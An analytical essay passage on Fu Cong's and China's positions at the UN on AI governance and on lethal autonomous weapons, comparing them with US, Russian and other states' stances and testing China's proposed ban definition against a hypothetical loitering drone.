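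He also asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's "internal and derived" risks. Internal risks (*neisheng* in Chinese) arise within the technology itself, such as when a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Derived risks follow from its use. The terms match those in China's domestic AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had updated on 14 September. In December 2024 he had named outside threats such as hackers and data fraud. His mention of internal risks came closer to Bengio's and Altman's concerns. In the summary, he does not mention the Hugging Face attack or repeat his earlier claim that political divisions are more dangerous than the technology.

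The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) includes two of his sharper points that are not in Xinhua's summary. He warned major powers against using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", and he said China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. Fu had not made the second point at the Council before, and he made it in front of three people who run American companies. Two of them, Altman and Amodei, were asking for common standards, so on this point they were closer to Fu than to the US government.

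Fu's call for more open-source AI is hard to reconcile with his call for oversight. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. There are good arguments for open models, including Delangue's that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies or countries, and China has a commercial interest in them. But a government that wants both openness and strict control should explain how it would handle a dangerous model after release, and the accounts of Fu's speech contain no such explanation.

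### The American refusal

Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. He also said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He offered to share the technology's benefits with "allies and partners". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

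The US position had changed much more than China's. In December 2024, Blinken had told the Council that its members should help to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", which went further than anything Fu asked for that day.

Some of Kratsios's doubts are reasonable, since a global regulator could be slow and governments that censor their own citizens would help to run it. But he was rejecting more than a regulator. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global safety standards, and an incident that begins in one country's laboratory and ends in another's health database is hard for one country to deal with alone. Russia, usually close to China at the UN, also preferred national control. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide how humans keep control of AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting.

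The American refusal also lets China praise global governance without much risk of having to obey it. Fu supports a global framework based on "broad consensus", which is impossible while the United States is opposed. China's support may be sincere, but so far it has required China to give up very little. Meanwhile, the two governments have reached a narrow deal outside the UN on AI incidents.

### Time for diplomacy, November 2026

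Fu returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he again warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. He also repeated the phrase from September about internal and derived risks.

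Fu made a new point, that technology has greatly shortened the cycle of gathering information, deciding and acting, according to Xinhua's Chinese account. He said that the more urgent a situation is and the more information pours in, the calmer governments need to be, so that mediators have time to work. Mozambique's foreign minister had made a related point in December 2024, when she said that fast innovation leaves governments less time to make policy, but Fu was talking about a crisis, where they may have minutes.

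It is a good point, and it doesn't depend on blaming Washington. Obvious measures follow from it, such as hotlines between capitals or an agreed delay before certain automated responses, but Xinhua's account contains only an appeal for restraint.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's AI bodies are the closest to the "main channel" that Fu keeps asking for. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that a group of experts advising the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. The Panel has forty members, who serve as individuals, and no country may have more than two. The Dialogue is an annual meeting on safe development, gaps in capacity, compatibility between national rules, and AI's social and economic effects.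 Both deal only with civilian AI.

The consensus soon broke down. According to CSIS, the United States told the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, that it opposed all multilateral governance of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly had to vote to appoint the Panel's members, and approved them 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly could go ahead without US support, but the Panel needs the cooperation of the leading AI companies to study their systems, and most of those companies are American.

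Both bodies have since started work. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres introduced the Panel's preliminary report with its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, shortly before the first Dialogue, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. In September, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, the Panel published a brief on AI agents that described the attack in detail. Diplomats therefore had a UN body's account of the incident before the Council met.

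China has welcomed both the Panel and the Dialogue. At the Dialogue's launch, Ma called them "important platforms" for communication and building consensus. Fu has asked for more from the UN. He wants developing countries to have a larger say, and in September 2026 he asked states to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards and soon agree on a global framework. The Dialogue can discuss all of this, but it cannot adopt binding rules, and the Panel is not supposed to recommend policies. States would have to negotiate a binding framework elsewhere. Xinhua reported that Fu used his September speech to invite more countries to join WAICO, and its summary does not mention the Panel or the Dialogue.

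### How typical the sharper speeches are

A University of Lodz study of 794 speeches that Chinese representatives gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025 measured which themes occurred together with AI. Development made up 40% of these co-occurrences and hegemony only 1.7%, which suggests that accusations of domination, such as Fu's attacks on technology barriers, are a very small part of what China says about AI at the UN.

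Counts like these can understate criticism. Fu's October 2024 speech was his most detailed attack on American controls, but its English text does not contain the word "hegemony". He spoke instead of monopoly, containment and an Iron Curtain. The UN's English record of his December speech contains "development" eleven times and "hegemony" once, although he spent a whole paragraph on cliques and barriers.

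Fu also criticizes Washington while talking about development, as when he says that export controls deny poor countries an equal right to technology. His sharper speeches are therefore less of an exception than the study's percentages suggest. He gave them in the Security Council with American officials in the room, and the two from 2026 fall outside the study's period.

The study also found that Chinese speakers leave out surveillance and enforcement. In December 2024, Fu did not respond to Blinken's remark about AI surveillance, apart from his general line on human dignity and human rights. His September 2026 call for public oversight of companies is a partial exception on enforcement, but the report of it does not specify which public body would oversee them or whether a foreign one could inspect a Chinese company.

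## Military AI and autonomous weapons

Fu was China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva during the early years of talks there on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in November 2017. The group works by consensus, so any country can block a result.

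### Fu's part in the Geneva talks

China's statements in these talks are hard to attribute to Fu personally. *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016) and *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), both from the archive of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, list China's speaker only as "Mr.", which could be Fu or any other man in the delegation.

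The Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law's *Correspondents' Reports* (2016) include two Chinese statements from that year on autonomous weapons. Diplomats Sun Lei and Li Chunjie, rather than Fu, gave them, and both mainly asked for more discussion. Fu's speeches in the collection are about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the arms trade. In the one on biological weapons, he called for a binding agreement with a way to verify that states comply.

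In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and argued that they could not judge whether an attack was proportionate and would make wars easier to start. It also dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase that many campaigners wanted in a treaty, as too vague. Fu probably approved the paper as ambassador, but it does not carry his name.

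### The 2018 definition

On 13 April 2018, during Fu's last spring in Geneva, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added China to its list of countries that supported a ban, which then had 26 countries. When the campaign asked for details, the delegation replied that the ban would cover use but not development or production, according to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018).

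A few days earlier, China had submitted a paper that defined these weapons by five characteristics. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, quoted them in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). China used them again in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) and made clear that it proposed to ban weapons with all five.

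This leaves out, for example, a drone with an explosive warhead. Its operator sends it to a stretch of road, where it looks for armoured vehicles, chooses one and dives into it. Nobody approves the target, but the operator can call the drone back until it hits.

| Characteristic | China's test | The drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguable, since the operator can step in |
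| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and gains abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed |

The drone fails to meet three of the ban's criteria, and failing to meet one would be enough to exclude it. In the 2022 paper, China also described "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, obey the laws of war and let people suspend them at any time. If the drone can reliably tell a tank from a school bus, it belongs in this category, even though most people would say that it picks its own targets.

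If the enemy jams the radio link, an ordinary event in battle, the operator can no longer recall the drone, so it stops being acceptable under China's description. But it isn't banned either, because it still attacks only armoured vehicles and does not learn. The drone then fits neither of the two categories China proposed.

Armies are also unlikely to want a weapon with all five characteristics. Such a weapon would kill indiscriminately, ignore orders to stop and develop in ways its owners did not expect. Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little. The blinding-laser protocol prohibits use and transfer but not manufacture, so a treaty that copied it would let states build even these weapons.

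### The arms control department and the 2021 paper

Fu's own words are easier to find after he took over the arms control department in Beijing later in 2018. In his speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, *Statement by Ambassador FU Cong, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2019), he said far more about American missiles than about autonomous weapons. He gave autonomous weapons one sentence, in which he supported further talks in Geneva and hoped for progress.

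He went further in November 2020, in his *Statement by Director-General FU Cong at the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (2020). Fu called for limits on the military use of new technology and for negotiations on AI, cyberspace, outer space and biotechnology to reach binding agreements or codes of conduct "as soon as possible". A code of conduct can be voluntary, so he did not commit China to a treaty, but his call was more urgent than those of China's delegates at the UN since. In October 2024 they wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and a year later "when the conditions are mature".

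The best-known document from Fu's time in the department is the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, who had succeeded Fu in Geneva, presented it in December 2021 and called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI. Fu very likely cleared the text, but it would be wrong to quote it as his.

In the paper, China asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It said that weapons should stay under human control, that humans should bear final responsibility, and that efforts should be made to ensure people can suspend the weapons at any time. It also called for training for operators, limits on the military use of data, and stricter rules for riskier systems. The paper never mentions autonomous weapons by name and proposes no ban. China accepted that countries would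 go on "developing advanced weapon systems".

The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish". The headline is correct, but "gibberish" is too harsh, because a rule that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time would exclude some real designs, such as a missile that picks its target after losing contact with its operator.

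### Fu's speeches in New York

Fu told the Security Council in October 2024 that AI must stay under human control at all times and that "machines' autonomous killing must be prevented". He did not repeat this demand in his December speech there.

Fu also said that the conflicts in Gaza and Lebanon had shown the harm to civilians from "AI-driven algorithms and remote manipulation". He did not name Israel or any weapon. The remote manipulation was probably the explosion of sabotaged pagers and radios across Lebanon that September, which had little to do with AI. The algorithms were probably systems such as Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army used Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The army replied that its analysts check targets independently.

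On either account, people approved the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under China's definition or almost anyone else's. China's proposed ban would not have affected the cases Fu chose. The 2021 paper's general principles on obeying the laws of war and reducing civilian deaths would apply to those cases, but the principles do not specify how long or how carefully a person must check the machine's recommendations.

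In September 2026, according to Xinhua's Chinese summary, Fu asked states to develop military AI prudently and to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. He opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, and said that humans must always keep final decision-making power.

That last phrase could be stricter than China's written position. If it means that a person decides on each attack, it rules out the drone on the road, which makes the final choice itself. If it means only that a person decides to launch the drone and may call it back, the drone is allowed. The summary does not show which meaning Fu intended.

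### China's votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, including China's. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It did not ban any weapons or start treaty negotiations, so China, which had called for a ban five years earlier, could have supported it while conceding almost nothing. Chinese is among the original languages of the resulting UN report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), so China almost certainly submitted its views anyway.

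In December 2024 the Assembly adopted two more resolutions. One arranged informal consultations in New York on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The other was the Assembly's first on military AI in general, and only North Korea and Russia voted against it. China, unlike Russia, voted against neither. In response to the second resolution's request for views, China repeated much of the 2021 paper and added that measures to reduce risk should not hamper innovation or peaceful uses.

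China's preference for Geneva probably explains some of its caution. Its delegates regularly call the weapons convention the "most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons, and China's *Working paper* (2025) repeats the point. China took capacity-building to the General Assembly, where a majority can act, but on weapons it prefers a forum where any state can block an agreement. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom all rejected new law there in 2018, so China could call for a treaty with little risk of having to join one.

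There is also a decent argument for negotiating in Geneva. The main military powers belong to the convention, and a treaty without them would mostly bind countries that were not going to build these weapons. But this does not explain why China would abstain on a request for governments' opinions.

### Criticism and the Chinese reply

Kania argued in 2018 that China's support for a ban was unlikely to stop it from building autonomous weapons. On the day its diplomats announced their position, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. She also found that a Chinese military dictionary from 2011 defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. That definition includes some weapons that China's diplomats would leave out of their ban.

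Kania suggested that China may have wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose voters are more likely to object to autonomous weapons. Christina Ellis's thesis *Silver Tongued* (2026) starts from a similar contrast between China's calls for regulation abroad and its development of the technology at home.

China replies that it never promised to give up military AI. In the 2022 paper, it argued that an attack involves several steps, from observing to deciding and acting, and a machine can do some of them without endangering civilians. For example, a reconnaissance drone may fly itself without hurting anyone. China therefore argued that a general ban could weaken countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and even restrict peaceful technology. It also wanted to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people.

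This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban all military autonomy, but it is less convincing for the drone, which performs every step of the attack by itself. For "acceptable" weapons like this one, China proposed that each country choose its own safeguards according to its "national situation". In 2016, however, it had complained that national reviews of new weapons were inadequate because they differ between countries and are not binding.

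The main problem is that other countries would have to take China's word that its operators can recall a drone, and China would have to take theirs. This depends largely on software, which an army can change overnight. The 2016, 2021 and 2022 papers do not suggest any way to check, even though Fu had asked for verification of biological weapons. At the 2020 conference he gave a similar assurance, that China "will not expand its nuclear arsenal to a large extent". American estimates of that arsenal have since risen from about 200 warheads to more than 600.

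Kania thought the Chinese military was still unlikely to send uncontrolled "killer robots" into battle. Its commanders value central control and are reluctant to trust their own officers with much freedom, let alone machines. That reluctance may be a better reason to believe China's statements on human control than anything its diplomats have signed, though it would not stop the army from using a drone it could recall.

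### Statements in 2026

In December 2024, Guterres told the Security Council that states must agree on new prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. The Geneva talks were still unfinished in March 2026, when their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

China's current disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke at UN talks on military AI on 15 June. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called military AI an "irreversible trend" and said that all relevant weapons should remain under human control at all times. His call for the UN to play an "appropriate role" was much less enthusiastic than Fu's call for it to be the "main channel" on AI in general. The summary mentions neither a ban nor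 a treaty.
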